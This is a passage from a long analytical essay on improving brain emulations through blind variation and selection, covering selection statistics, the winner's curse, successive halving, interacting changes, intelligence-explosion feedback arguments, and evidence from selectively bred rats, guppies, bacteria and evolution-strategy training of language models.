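The same arithmetic applies to choosing embryos. Parents using in vitro fertilisation could have a clinic read the DNA of several embryos and implant the one with the highest predicted intelligence. According to the blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), Shulman and Bostrom simulated 10 million couples in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), assuming a standard deviation of 7.5 points among a couple's embryos. They found that the best of 10 gained 11.5 points on average. The formula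 gives the same answer (1.54 × 7.5) if μ is zero and r is 1.

Embryo selection looks much easier than selection among variants because the embryos are ordinary siblings. The average one is no worse than the child the parents would have had anyway, so choosing the better of even two is a gain. In the emulation example, the average variant is 10 points worse than the original. Even with a perfect test, the best of 10 would be about 2 points worse than the original, and the experimenters would need several dozen variants for the best one to be an improvement.

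Embryo selection has been limited by the accuracy of genetic scores. In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019) used a score that explained about 4% of the differences in intelligence between people, a correlation of about 0.2. In their simulations, the best of 10 embryos gained only about 3 IQ points. They also looked at 28 large families with grown children and found that the child with the highest genetic score for height was usually not the tallest. Returns also diminish quickly as the number of embryos grows. The paper used an approximation to put the gain from 1,000 embryos at about 1.7 times the gain from 10, while the exact expected maximum gives 2.1 times.

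Experimenters could give each variant of an emulation real work and watch how it does, whereas a clinic has to predict an adult's ability from DNA, decades in advance. If the experimenters weren't sure about a result, they could run the test again.

### How much depends on the tail

The gain of 14 points from a million variants assumes that the effects follow a normal curve even almost five standard deviations above the average, which there is no particular reason to expect. Suppose the curve is unchanged below −10 but only half as wide above it, so that changes can do great damage but seldom do much good. With a perfect test, the best of 1,000 would then be about 2 points worse than the original, and the best of a million only about 2 points better. If the effects followed a two-sided exponential distribution, with the same standard deviation but more extreme cases, the best of 1,000 would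 gain about 14 points and the best of a million about 38.

The pessimistic version seems more plausible for blind changes. In Fisher's model, the best a change can do is take a brain to the optimum, but it can move the brain any distance away from it. A search on software also gives some evidence of lopsided effects. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had language models rewrite their own instructions. In each generation, a model wrote four new versions, and the program kept the best one if it scored higher than the current version on a small set of tasks. After the first generation, only 4 to 39% of new versions were real improvements, depending on the model and the task, and occasional disasters gave the distribution a long tail on the bad side. This is weak evidence about brains, because instructions for a language model are very different from settings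 in a brain.

The experimenters could test their first 1,000 variants thoroughly to learn how the good changes are distributed up to about three standard deviations above the average, but they would still be guessing about what a million variants might contain.

### Lucky winners

The top scorer in a large group is usually both good and lucky. In the example with 1,000 variants and an accuracy of 0.7, the winner scores about 13 points above the original on average, but only about 1 point of that is true gain and the other 12 are luck. With a million variants, the winner appears to gain about 25 points but really gains 7, so the overstatement grows to about 18. In general, the overstatement equals i × σ × (1 − r²)/r.

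Statisticians call this the winner's curse. If every variant took an equally long test, the top scorer is still the best bet among the variants. *Valuing Winners* (2026) points out that someone who wants the best option cares about true outcomes, not about how well the estimates match them. But the top score can mislead the experimenters when they use it to decide whether the winner should replace the original. In the example with 1,000 variants, more than a third of the winners would be worse than the original, despite appearing far better.

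The experimenters could set a higher bar. For a single choice in which luck affects each candidate independently, Hu and Tang's rule is to accept a variant only if its measured gain exceeds −μ times the variance due to luck divided by the variance of the true effects. In the example, this threshold is 10 × 26/25, or about 10.4 points. A variant that scored 10 points above the original would not be worth keeping on that evidence, because most changes are harmful and the variant is more likely to be a bad one that got lucky than a very good one. The rule assumes that the experimenters know the original's ability exactly, which they nearly would, since they could test as many untouched copies as they liked. It also requires good estimates of μ and σ.

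A more direct remedy is to test the winner again on new tasks, using the copy saved before its first test, which has had no practice. Reusing the old tasks would repeat some of the luck. If a change happened to make the variant think of the trick to one puzzle, it would probably think of it again. The experimenters should judge the winner by the second score alone, because averaging it with the first would bring back part of the overstatement.

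The same problem builds up if the experimenters reuse their tasks from one round to the next. The search would gradually pick out changes that happened to suit those tasks, even though no variant would remember them. In Hu and Tang's main study, loops that used the same 16 tasks throughout to choose between versions ended up with instructions that scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on those tasks than on new ones. With 256 tasks, the gap was only 1 to 5 points. Comparing the first and latest instructions on 64 new tasks removed the average bias, though individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

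Measuring the gain accurately did not necessarily increase it. When the loops used more tasks to choose between versions, the real improvement grew on a question-classification benchmark but not on one of school mathematics problems. Over a whole run, stricter rules for accepting a new version did no better than keeping whichever version scored highest. Retesting would therefore prevent the experimenters from overestimating their gains, but it is less clear how much it would speed up the search.

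### Longer tests

A longer test is more accurate because ability helps throughout, while good and bad luck tend to cancel out. The Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists have used since 1910, gives the size of the effect. If a test has reliability ρ, a test k times as long has reliability

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

The table applies this to the example, assuming a one-hour test has an accuracy of 0.7. The last two columns are for the top scorer among 1,000 variants.

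| Length of test | Test accuracy | Apparent gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.70 | 13.2 | 1.3 |
| 2 hours | 0.81 | 10.0 | 3.1 |
| 4 hours | 0.89 | 8.2 | 4.4 |
| 10 hours | 0.95 | 7.0 | 5.4 |
| 50 hours | 0.99 | 6.4 | 6.0 |

With 1,000 variants, lengthening the test from one hour to ten adds about 4 points. Giving the one-hour test to ten times as many variants takes the same amount of testing but adds only about 2. Tests longer than ten hours add little more, since even a perfect test gains only 6.2 points with 1,000 variants. Whether it is better to lengthen the test or add variants depends on how many variants there already are. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* makes the same point about embryos. With only three to choose from, a perfect predictor is not much better than a noisy one, because the best of three isn't far above average, but with 300 it becomes more useful.

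The formula assumes that the extra questions measure the same thing as the old ones, and it doesn't test whether that is the right thing to measure. A very long vocabulary test would measure vocabulary almost perfectly, but if vocabulary correlated at only 0.6 with engineering skill, the test's accuracy in predicting engineering skill could never exceed 0.6.

### Successive halving

Most variants are bad enough that a short test can rule them out, so it would be wasteful to give them all a long one. Programmers face a similar problem when they tune machine-learning systems, because they may have hundreds of combinations of settings to try and each takes a long time to train. Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015), in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, recommended a method called successive halving, which Karnin and colleagues had published in 2013. With 1,024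 variants it would go like this:

1. Test all 1,024 for one hour each and drop the 512 with the lowest scores.
2. Test the remaining 512 for two hours each, on new tasks, and drop the worse half again.
3. Test the remaining 256 for four hours each, and continue in this way, halving the number of variants and doubling the length of the test at every stage.
4. At the tenth stage, test the last two variants for 512 hours each and keep the better one.

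Every stage takes 1,024 hours of testing, because the number of variants halves each time the length of the test doubles. The ten stages together take 10,240 hours. Giving the 512-hour test to all 1,024 variants would take 524,288 hours, about 51 times as much. Using new tasks at each stage also removes most of the effect of luck, since a mediocre variant would have to be lucky many times in a row to win.

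Successive halving saves time by giving long tests only to the strongest candidates. If every variant gets the same test, it must be long enough to separate the best variant from the second best, so even hopeless variants get a long test. In Jamieson and Talwalkar's experiments on machine-learning problems, successive halving typically reached comparable results about ten times faster than the standard methods.

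In the running example, the risk of dropping the best variant early is small. A variant 16 points better than the average has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of finishing in the bottom half after one hour. If the accuracy of the one-hour test were 0.2 instead of 0.7, the chance would be about one in four, and the experimenters would do better to start with fewer variants and a longer first test. *On Hyperparameter Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms* (2020) describes this choice between many candidates and long tests as the method's main difficulty.

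Successive halving uses less computing than giving all the variants the 512-hour test at once, but it takes about twice as long. The stages have to follow one another, so the finalists experience 1,023 hours of testing, or about 128 eight-hour working days.

### Abilities that take time to show

Successive halving works only if the variants that do well in short tests would mostly do well in long tests too. Otherwise, as *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) warns, it may throw out the variants that would have done best in the end.

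Learning speed is the clearest problem. Suppose one variant solves 20 problems an hour and never improves, while another starts at 18 an hour and gets faster by one problem an hour for every ten hours of practice. If each test starts from the saved copy, the second variant averages fewer than 20 problems an hour in every test up to 32 hours. It comes out ahead only in the 64-hour test, and the experimenters would almost certainly have dropped it by then, even though it would be far more useful than the first after a few months of work. They could reduce the problem by testing how quickly variants learn something new, such as an invented language or an unfamiliar branch of mathematics, and by scoring their improvement instead of their total. But a variant that learns an artificial language quickly in an afternoon may still be slow to learn a profession.

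Judgement is hard to test because its results arrive late. A manager might make a handful of important decisions in a year, and it can take several more years to find out which were right. But if the experimenters saved the original emulation ten years ago, it knows nothing of what has happened since, so they can give its variants real decisions from those ten years and check the answers immediately. Each variant could work through hundreds of these cases. The experimenters would have to supply the information people had at the time, and they would still be testing judgement on paper, without the pressure of living with the decision.

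Original ideas are so rare that the number someone has in a short period depends mostly on luck. Suppose a month of a mathematician's output has a reliability of only 0.05 as a measure of originality. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the experimenters would need about 18 months of output for a test accuracy of 0.7, and nearly seven years for 0.9. Someone also has to judge the ideas, which may be quick for a proof but can take years for a new theory.

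Copying can shorten the wait, though not the total amount of work. Instead of running one copy of a variant for 18 months, the experimenters could run 18 copies for one month each on different problems and combine the results. This works if the test is long only to average out luck. Long runs are still needed when an ability takes a long time to appear, as in a research programme where each result builds on the last, or when a change does its harm slowly, which was Sotala's reason for wanting extended tests.

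## How gains add up over repeated rounds, and where they stop

One round finds the best variant in one batch, and making the batch bigger soon adds very little. Repeating the round avoids this limit because each new batch starts from the last winner. The total gain would depend mostly on whether changes that help separately still help together, and on how many settings the experimenters are trying to adjust.

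### Procedures for repeating the search

The simplest procedure is called hill climbing. Imagine every possible combination of settings as a place on a map, where the height of the ground is the ability of an emulation with those settings. The climber never sees the map, only the height at the places it tries:

1. Make a small change to a copy of the original and test it.
2. If the copy does better than the original, by more than luck would explain, make it the new original. Otherwise discard it.
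3. Repeat.

Copying, changing and testing emulations is hill climbing with a batch of variants at each step. It stops at the first peak it reaches, where every small change makes the emulation worse, even if a very different version would be better. Programmers often deal with this by starting again from a different point, or by sometimes accepting a slightly worse variant. Owners who had scanned several people could start a climb from each scan.

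An evolutionary algorithm keeps a whole population instead of a single best variant:

1. Make a few hundred variants and test them.
2. Keep the best fifth as parents.
3. Make each child from two parents, choosing at random which parent supplies each altered setting. This is called recombination.
4. Add a few new random changes to each child.
5. Test the children and go back to step 2.

An evolution strategy, despite the name, need not keep any of the variants it tests. In the version that programmers use for systems with many settings, it works like this:

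1. Make a batch of copies and nudge every setting in every copy up or down by a small random amount.
2. Test them all.
3. For each setting, work out whether upward or downward nudges went with higher scores.
4. Move each setting of the original slightly in the better direction, and start again from there.

Nobody has yet tested the emulation that becomes the new original. Bad variants are as useful as good ones here, because if a small change did harm, the opposite change may help.

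### Adding winners together

Recombination and evolution strategies can both combine changes tried in different copies because the copies came from one original. Each variant is the original plus a list of edits, such as "5% more of this receptor in these cells", and every cell in one copy has a counterpart in the others, so researchers can apply one variant's edits to another. They could not do this with edits to single synapses in emulations of two different people, because they could not tell which synapses in the two brains match. Changes to a cell type would be easier to carry over, though they might not have the same effect.

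Combining improvements could gain much more than keeping only the best one. In the earlier example, 1,000 blind changes have effects that average −10 points, with an (invented) standard deviation of 5. About 23 of the changes would be improvements, adding nearly 2 points each on average. With a perfect test, keeping only the best one gains about 6 points. If the effects added up, making all 23 changes to one copy would gain about 42 points.

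Test accuracy also matters more when experimenters combine changes. With an accuracy of 0.7, few scores are high enough to show that a change probably helped, and combining those changes gains only about 2 points. With an accuracy of 0.95, which took a ten-hour test in the example, the gain is about 30 points. The same improvement in accuracy added only 4 points when the experimenters kept a single winner.

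Recombination can also produce large gains without any new changes. Suppose two parents differ in 100 settings, and each has the better version of 50. A child that takes each setting at random from either parent will also have 50 of the better versions on average, but with a standard deviation of 5, so the best of 1,000 children will have about 66. A commenter on *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* (2008), an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, relied on a textbook by the physicist David MacKay to argue that recombination speeds up evolution in proportion to the square root of the length of the genome. The example shows where the square root comes from, since the standard deviation of 5 is half the square root of 100, but it assumes that each setting contributes separately to ability. Yudkowsky replied that he still had to reconcile MacKay's result with other estimates of how fast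 selection can work.

### When changes interfere

The gains from separate changes often would not add up. Two changes might correct the same fault, so that making both overcorrects it. If dopamine levels were slightly too low in the original, two variants that raised them in different ways could both do better, and a copy with both changes could do worse than either. One change can also depend on another. For example, a mutation that improved memory in mice no longer did so when the mice also had a second mutation, which did nothing by itself.

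The biologist Stuart Kauffman and his colleagues developed a simple model of this in the late 1980s, called the NK model. It has N parts, each of which can be in one of two states. Each part's contribution to overall performance depends on its own state and the states of K other parts. For each part, the modeller draws a separate random contribution for every combination of those states. Overall performance is the average of the N parts' contributions.

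If K is 0, the parts do not affect one another, so improvements found separately add up exactly. There is only one peak, and a hill climber can reach it from anywhere by changing one part at a time. At the other extreme, K is N − 1 and every part affects every other. Changing one part gives every part a new random contribution, so the fitness of one combination does not help predict the fitness of its neighbours. The average number of peaks is 2ᴺ/(N + 1), or about 50,000 for a system with 20 parts. Each step up roughly halves the share of neighbours that are better still, so a climber that starts at random gets stuck after a few steps. Recombination does not help either, because the child of two good parents is no better than a random guess.

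Brains must be somewhere in between, but nobody knows where. In models of the crustacean stomach circuit, the region of good settings had a complicated shape, which suggests that the settings interact a good deal. On the other hand, the genetic scores used in embryo selection add up the small effects of many gene variants, and they have some predictive power. The size of the changes matters too. If ability varies smoothly with the settings, the effects of very small changes almost add up, for the same reason that a short stretch of a curve looks straight.

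Experimenters could test the combinations rather than assume how the gains combine. The 23 winners in the example make 253 pairs, far fewer than the 1,000 variants in the original batch. Experimenters could also add the winners one at a time and drop any that stopped helping. This would protect them from harmful combinations, but it would not recover the gains that failed to add up.

### The price of many settings

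Suppose the experimenters want to measure each setting's slope, or how much the score rises or falls when they turn that setting up. As before, luck gives scores on a one-hour test a standard deviation of 5.1 points, and the experimenters already know the original's average score. They need about 200 runs per setting to have an 80% chance of detecting a change worth 1 point. Trying 50 global dials one at a time therefore takes about 10,000 runs, and trying 30,000 properties of cell types about 6 million.

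Changing every setting at once, as an evolution strategy does, takes fewer runs than changing them one at a time, because each run gives some information about every setting. If the effects add up, about 800 runs are enough for all 50 settings. With more settings, though, each nudge has to be smaller, or the variants will be too badly disturbed to test. Smaller nudges have smaller effects, which are harder to distinguish from luck. If the total disturbance stays the same, the number of runs still grows in proportion to the number of settings, so 30,000 settings need about half a million runs, and 100 trillion synapses need more than a quadrillion.

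A search that sees only scores generally needs more steps when there are more settings to adjust. *Random Gradient-Free Minimization of Convex Functions* (Nesterov and Spokoiny, 2017) proved that with n settings, a search that tries random directions and sees only the resulting scores needs at most about n times as many steps as one that can calculate the slope directly. *Optimal Rates for Zero-Order Convex Optimization* (Duchi, Jordan and colleagues, 2015) showed that no method that sees only scores can do much better than this in general. Both papers assume a landscape without false peaks, so improving a brain would probably be harder. The 2015 result also relies on comparing two combinations of settings under identical random conditions, which experimenters could not quite manage with emulations.

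Programmers who train artificial neural networks find the slope for every setting at once by working backwards through the network's calculations, which takes about as much computing as a few runs. Owners of an emulation could try this, but the calculated slope would mostly reflect chance events in one particular run. Real neurons fire in an all-or-nothing way, and a test lasts for hours, during which tiny differences grow into completely different trains of thought. The method might work better for short tasks, such as recognising a picture.

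The practical alternative is to search only a few settings, but this limits what the search can find. In Fisher's model, if n traits matter and each of m settings moves the brain along its own random line, the best combination of values closes 1 − √(1 − m/n) of the distance to the optimum. Fifty settings would close about 29% of the distance if 100 traits matter, but only 2.5% if 1,000 do. After that, more rounds of adjusting the same settings would bring no further improvement.

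### Shrinking gains

If each round adds 2 points, ten rounds add 20. If the first round adds 2 points and each later round adds 20% less than the one before, ten rounds add about 9, and the total stays below 10 however many rounds follow. In general, if the first gain is g and each later gain is q times the one before, with q between 0 and 1, the total stays below g/(1 − q).

Fisher's model gives a series of this type, because the average attempt closes at best about 0.2/n of the remaining distance to the optimum, where n is the number of traits. At that rate, halving the distance takes around 350 attempts with 100 traits and around 35,000 with 10,000 traits. The total gain can't exceed the original distance.

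Gains could also shrink each round while their total grows without limit. This happens if the second round gains half as much as the first, the third gains a third as much as the first, and so on. But the total grows so slowly that it takes more than 12,000 rounds to reach 20 points.

Experimenters would find it hard to tell from the first few rounds which pattern their gains were following. In the example where gains shrink by 20% each round, the tenth round adds only about a quarter of a point, and detecting that reliably would take about 2,800 one-hour runs. Experimenters might well stop before the ceiling because they could no longer measure any progress.

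A ceiling also applies only to one set of settings. When adjusting those settings stops bringing gains, the experimenters can change cell types or add tissue that the original never had, and the early rounds of the new search may bring gains again. An optimist could reasonably imagine a long sequence of such searches, each with its own ceiling, but each would have more settings than the last and cost more to run.

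### Could the search feed itself?

So far we have assumed that the people or emulations running the search do not improve. If the winning emulations run the next round, the gains might grow rather than shrink. This is the basis of the claim that emulations could start an intelligence explosion by running evolutionary algorithms on themselves.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, illustrated the idea with the first nuclear reactor, built at the University of Chicago in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The reaction dies away if each split causes, on average, even slightly fewer than one further split. In the Chicago reactor the average reached 1.0006, and output doubled every two minutes. Similarly, if each round of a search gained 10% more than the last, a first gain of 2 points would add up to 32 after ten rounds and about 115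 after twenty, by which point an IQ-like scale would no longer mean anything. Yudkowsky admitted that the comparison is inexact, because a reactor repeats the same event, while every improvement to a mind has to be a new one.

In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), a collection of blog posts about intelligence explosions, Hanson expected the builders of the first emulations to cut corners in the software, making it several orders of magnitude cheaper to run, with easy savings at first and much harder ones later. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could save so much without understanding how the emulation worked, and argued that a technique powerful enough to make an emulation a thousand times more efficient without driving it insane could also make it smarter. Hanson answered that he assumed the first emulation would include far more detail than it needed. If so, most of the savings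 would come from leaving out detail, and would be little evidence that anyone could improve the emulation's thinking.

Shulman contributed a small model of the feedback to the same debate. Let s be the knowledge that researchers have accumulated about improving emulations, measured in years of work, let h be the amount of hardware, and let e be the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Knowledge then grows at the rate

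ds/dt = h × e,

and e itself depends on s, because more knowledge makes emulations cheaper to run. For knowledge to keep doubling at regular intervals, e must grow exactly in proportion to s. If e grows only as the square root of s, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before. If e grows as the square of s, each takes half as long, and the model explodes.

Shulman argued that ten times as much hardware as steady growth requires would produce an immediate explosion. This is true in the sense that everything would happen ten times as fast. But hardware (h) changes only the pace in his equation, so adding more can't turn a process that is slowing down into one that speeds up. The important factor is how quickly new knowledge makes further progress easier, which the model takes as an input.

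In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) asked which ways of creating intelligence are "extendible", meaning that people can easily improve the method and so get more intelligent results. Ordinary reproduction is not obviously extendible, because getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Emulation isn't either, because making an accurate emulation more accurate does not make it more intelligent. Chalmers thought emulation could still help, for example if people modified the emulated brains or studied them to understand how thinking works, but that the extension would have to come from some other method. He considered artificial evolution likely to be extendible. The loop of copying and testing is a form of artificial evolution that starts from an emulation, so on his account it might provide the extension that emulation lacks.

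He also argued that an intelligence explosion requires increases in intelligence to bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He allowed that this condition could fail, either because more intelligent systems are not necessarily better designers or because the gains shrink with each generation. If a 10% increase in intelligence led to a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, intelligence would level off only about 21% above where it began.

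The last possibility is the most serious for a blind search, because such a search hardly uses design ability. A cleverer experimenter still has to wait for a ten-hour test to finish, and their random changes are no more likely to help than anyone else's. Improved emulations could write better tests and organise the work more efficiently, but the savings would be limited. They would help most by choosing which changes to try, and the more they did so, the less blind the search would be. An explosion would therefore have to come mostly from better understanding, although blind search might produce the first minds capable of that understanding.

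Hanson also gives reasons to expect little from any single improvement. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson, April 20, 2016* (2016), which is mainly about artificial intelligence, he argues that the brain seems to have many modules, and that one task may use several. The more modules there are, the less an improvement to any one adds. If a mind had 100 equally important modules and its performance was their average, doubling the performance of one would improve the whole by about 1%. Hanson also notes that complex systems usually improve through many small changes rather than a few big ones. Repeated search is quite a good way to find many small changes, so this is an argument for slow progress rather than none.

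Hanson's expectation that such gains would not dramatically affect a society of emulations is more plausible than it may sound, because owners could already fill each job with copies of the scanned person best suited to it. Another 9 points would be valuable but would probably matter less than copying did. Hanson would be wrong if the gains did not level off, or if a modest gain were enough for emulations to work out how their own minds functioned.

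### Learning from the records

Yudkowsky distinguished sharply between blind search and insight. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, he described an insight as a piece of knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve, as calculus did. Natural selection mostly tries small variations on what already exists. He imagined creatures that evolved the ability to add 5 to a number, and later the ability to add 6 to odd numbers. Eventually their special cases covered nearly everything they met, so general addition would have brought no advantage and never evolved. A blind search on emulations could easily collect a trick for each type of question in the tests and never develop a general method.

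He acknowledged that evolution had occasionally found something almost as general as an insight. Examples are the ribosome, the part of a cell that can build a huge variety of proteins, and the learning rules of neurons. A search that improved one of those learning rules would gain much more than one that found a trick.

People disagree about how much can be done without insight. The roboticist Hans Moravec, writing for the website Edge, expected robots to advance through stages like those of vertebrate evolution, and thought trial and error would be enough wherever insight failed. In *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, Yudkowsky accepted that some methods of building minds without understanding them would eventually work, given enough computing. But he compared people who rely on them to alchemists who memorised many facts about acids when they needed chemistry. One reply was that some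 systems may be a mass of details, with no compact theory to discover.

Experimenters working with emulations might not have to choose between blind search and theory, because the search would produce data for a theory. Koene (2011), a neuroscientist who promotes emulation research, describes access to every operation of a mind as a way to discover, through gradual and tentative changes, how to modify its abilities. For every run, the experimenters could store the change, the score and the activity of every cell. They could then compare a successful copy with an unchanged one on the same problem, find when their activity first differed in a way that affected the result, and trace the difference back to the altered cells. If this suggested an explanation, they could use it to predict the effects of untried changes, and test those next. Failed changes would be useful too, much as neurologists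 have learned what parts of the brain do from patients with injuries.

The experimenters could train a statistical model on the records to predict a variant's score from its list of changes, and test only the variants with the best predicted scores. This would guide their search even before anyone could explain why the predictions worked.

With either approach, the number of records needed grows with the number of settings. Fifty settings have 50 separate effects and 1,225 possible interactions between pairs, which the experimenters could estimate fairly well from some tens of thousands of runs. With 30,000 properties of cell types, there are about 450 million pairs, and the experimenters would have to guess which ones were worth examining. If the settings were single synapses, they could never collect enough scores to estimate all the effects, and would need a theory of what the synapses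 were doing.

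## What blind selection has achieved in animals and artificial neural networks

Breeders and programmers have already run similar searches on brains and networks they did not understand. Breeders choose parents by how the animals perform, without knowing what the genes do. Programmers have recently improved large artificial neural networks by changing their weights at random and testing the results. A weight is a number that sets the strength of one connection, much as a number in an emulation would describe a synapse. These searches provide some real figures to compare with the invented ones used so far, although each was easier than improving an emulation in at least one important way.

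### Rats bred to learn a maze

In the 1920s the psychologist Robert Tryon, at Berkeley, began breeding rats for their ability to learn a maze. He ran each of 142 rats 19 times through a maze with 17 blind alleys and counted how often it entered one. He mated the rats that made the fewest errors with each other, and likewise those that made the most, and repeated this in every generation. By the seventh generation the two lines hardly overlapped. He continued for more than ten more generations, but the lines moved little further apart.

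Tryon's "bright" rats did well partly because they suited his maze. In 1949 another psychologist, L. V. Searle, compared the bright and dull lines on about thirty measures and found no general difference in learning ability. The dull rats did as well or better on some tasks, such as escaping from water. Searle thought that much of the difference in the maze came from motivation and fear. The bright rats were keen on food, which was the reward in Tryon's maze, while the dull rats cared less about food and were afraid of the mechanical parts of the apparatus.

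The advantage could also depend on how the animals grew up. In 1958 Cooper and Zubek tested a different pair of bright and dull lines, from McGill University. Among rats raised in ordinary cages, the dull ones made about 40% more errors. The two lines did equally badly when raised in bare cages, and almost equally well when raised in cages full of objects to explore. If an emulation's owners tested all their variants under one set of conditions, they could wrongly assume that the winner would also be better under others.

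### Guppies bred for larger brains

A group led by the biologist Alexander Kotrschal selected guppies for brain size instead of performance. As *Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies* explains, researchers can weigh a guppy's brain only by dissecting it, so they let each pair breed at least twice and then killed the parents. They began with 75 pairs in each of three separate stocks and bred a large-brained and a small-brained line from each stock. They scored the pairs by how far their brains exceeded the size predicted from their body length. In the first generation they bred from the offspring of the top and bottom quarter, and after that from the offspring of the 30 most extreme pairs.

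The large-brained and small-brained lines separated quickly. *Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish* reports a 9% difference in relative brain size between them after two generations, and *On the role of body size, brain size, and eye size* reports 13.6% after four. For the fifth generation, the same paper cites an unpublished figure of about 12.5%, while *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* reports 15.4%, along with 11.9% more neurons in the large-brained fish. If both lines moved equally far from where they started, the large-brained fish gained only about half of each difference.

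Larger brains seem to help fish learn some tasks but not others. In *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*, Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) defend their finding that large-brained females did better in a learning task, after the biologists Healy and Rowe challenged the conclusion that larger brains learn better. In *A larger brain confers a benefit*, Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2014) found that large-brained males were also quicker to learn the way through a maze to a female. But brain size did not predict how fish learned in a later test on 96 females, in which the rewarded choice kept changing.

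The large-brained fish also had smaller guts (by about 20% in males and 8% in females) and produced about 19% fewer offspring in their first brood, according to the group's first report on these lines, in *Current Biology* in 2013. These drawbacks matter little for an emulation, which needs neither a gut nor offspring. Other side effects might matter more. Selecting for brain size also changed traits the breeders had not selected for. It altered the males' sexual traits and, according to *Artificial selection on relative brain size reveals a positive genetic correlation* (Kotrschal, Lievens and colleagues, 2014), gave the fish a more "proactive" personality.

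### Fifty thousand generations of bacteria

The longest record of gains from blind selection comes from organisms without brains. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a single ancestral strain. Every day his laboratory moves one hundredth of each population to a fresh flask with a little glucose, where the bacteria multiply for between six and seven generations until the glucose runs out. The fastest-growing bacteria leave the most descendants without anyone choosing them. The laboratory measures fitness by letting evolved bacteria compete with the ancestral strain in the same flask and comparing how fast they multiply.

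After 50,000 generations, the bacteria were about 70% fitter than the ancestor. Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski (2013) found that their fitness at generation t, relative to the ancestor, closely followed

(1 + bt)ᵃ,

where b is about 0.005 and a is about 0.1. On this curve, roughly half the gain came in the first 5,000 generations and the other half took another 45,000. The curve has no ceiling, but it would take over 200,000 generations for fitness to double. This supports the pattern described earlier in which gains keep shrinking but their total never stops growing. An emulation's owners could not afford anything like 50,000 rounds, so the quick early gains are the ones that would matter to them.

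Lenski's laboratory regularly freezes samples of its evolving *E. coli* and can thaw and regrow them later, much as one could save and rerun emulations. After more than 30,000 generations, one population began to feed on citrate, which had always been in the flasks but which *E. coli* normally cannot use when oxygen is present. Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) thawed earlier bacteria from that population and let them evolve again. Only bacteria from after generation 20,000 developed the ability again, which suggests that it depended on earlier mutations and that a short search would not have found it.

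The bacteria also lost abilities they did not need in their flasks. All twelve populations lost the ability to grow on the sugar ribose within about 2,000 generations. Emulations could just as easily lose abilities that their tests do not cover.

### What breeders start with

The rats and guppies improved quickly because breeders reshuffled gene variants that already existed in the population instead of waiting for useful mutations. The fast response in all three guppy stocks supports this explanation. Many animals had already lived and bred with these variants, and natural selection had removed most of the disastrous ones. The average offspring is therefore about as capable as its parents, as with embryo selection, but blind changes to an emulation have not been screened in this way.

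Lenski's bacteria are a closer match, because each population began with almost no variation and depended on new mutations. But each flask holds hundreds of millions of cells by the end of the day, so selection can act on an enormous number of mutations using very few resources. Experimenters would not have the resources to test nearly as many changes to emulations.

The experimenters could still gain part of the breeders' advantage if they had scanned many people. They could measure how much each property of a cell type varies between healthy brains and keep their changes within that range, so that every value they tried would already have worked in somebody. A value might still fail in the emulation, because the work on crustacean circuits found that a setting that suits one circuit can break another. But it should be safer than a random value, and the experimenters would not need to know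 what the property does.

### Random changes to trained networks

Programmers usually train neural networks by gradient descent, which follows the slopes of all the weights at once. In 2017 Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI showed that an evolution strategy, which randomly changes the weights of many copies and then moves the weights toward the changes that score well, could compete with gradient-based methods on Atari games and simulated robots. Their networks began with random weights and were small by later standards, with no more than a few million weights. They used large batches of variants, but later papers disagree about the size. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) puts it at 10,000, while *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) gives a maximum of 1,440.

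Qiu and colleagues applied the method to language models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, using only 30 variants at a time. Gradient descent had already trained these models on large amounts of text. In one task, Countdown, a model had to combine a few numbers to reach a target, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. The researchers also trained the same models with two kinds of reinforcement learning, PPO and GRPO, which use gradients to make a model's more successful answers more likely. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, using whichever version of PPO or GRPO did best.

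| Model | Before | Best of PPO and GRPO | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 0.7 | 14.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 10.0 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 66.8 |
| Llama, 1 billion | 0.4 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 3.2 | 39.4 | 51.6 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

The evolution strategy did best with every model, even though the researchers tuned reinforcement learning separately for each one and used the same settings throughout for their own method. Both methods had the same number of attempts at the problems. Others have found a smaller advantage. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) calls the method competitive with GRPO, and Sarkar and colleagues report similar performance on Qwen models. Even equal performance is remarkable, because the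 evolution strategy uses only scores.

Sarkar and colleagues found a way to use far more variants. Normally a computer has to process a full set of altered weights for each variant, which is slow. They made the random changes simple enough that the computer could use the original weights for every variant and add a small correction for each. With many variants, this made training about a hundred times faster. Under simple assumptions, Kaya and Hashemi (2026) calculated in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* that the simplification adds only about 0.1% to the random error in a layer 4,096 units wide.

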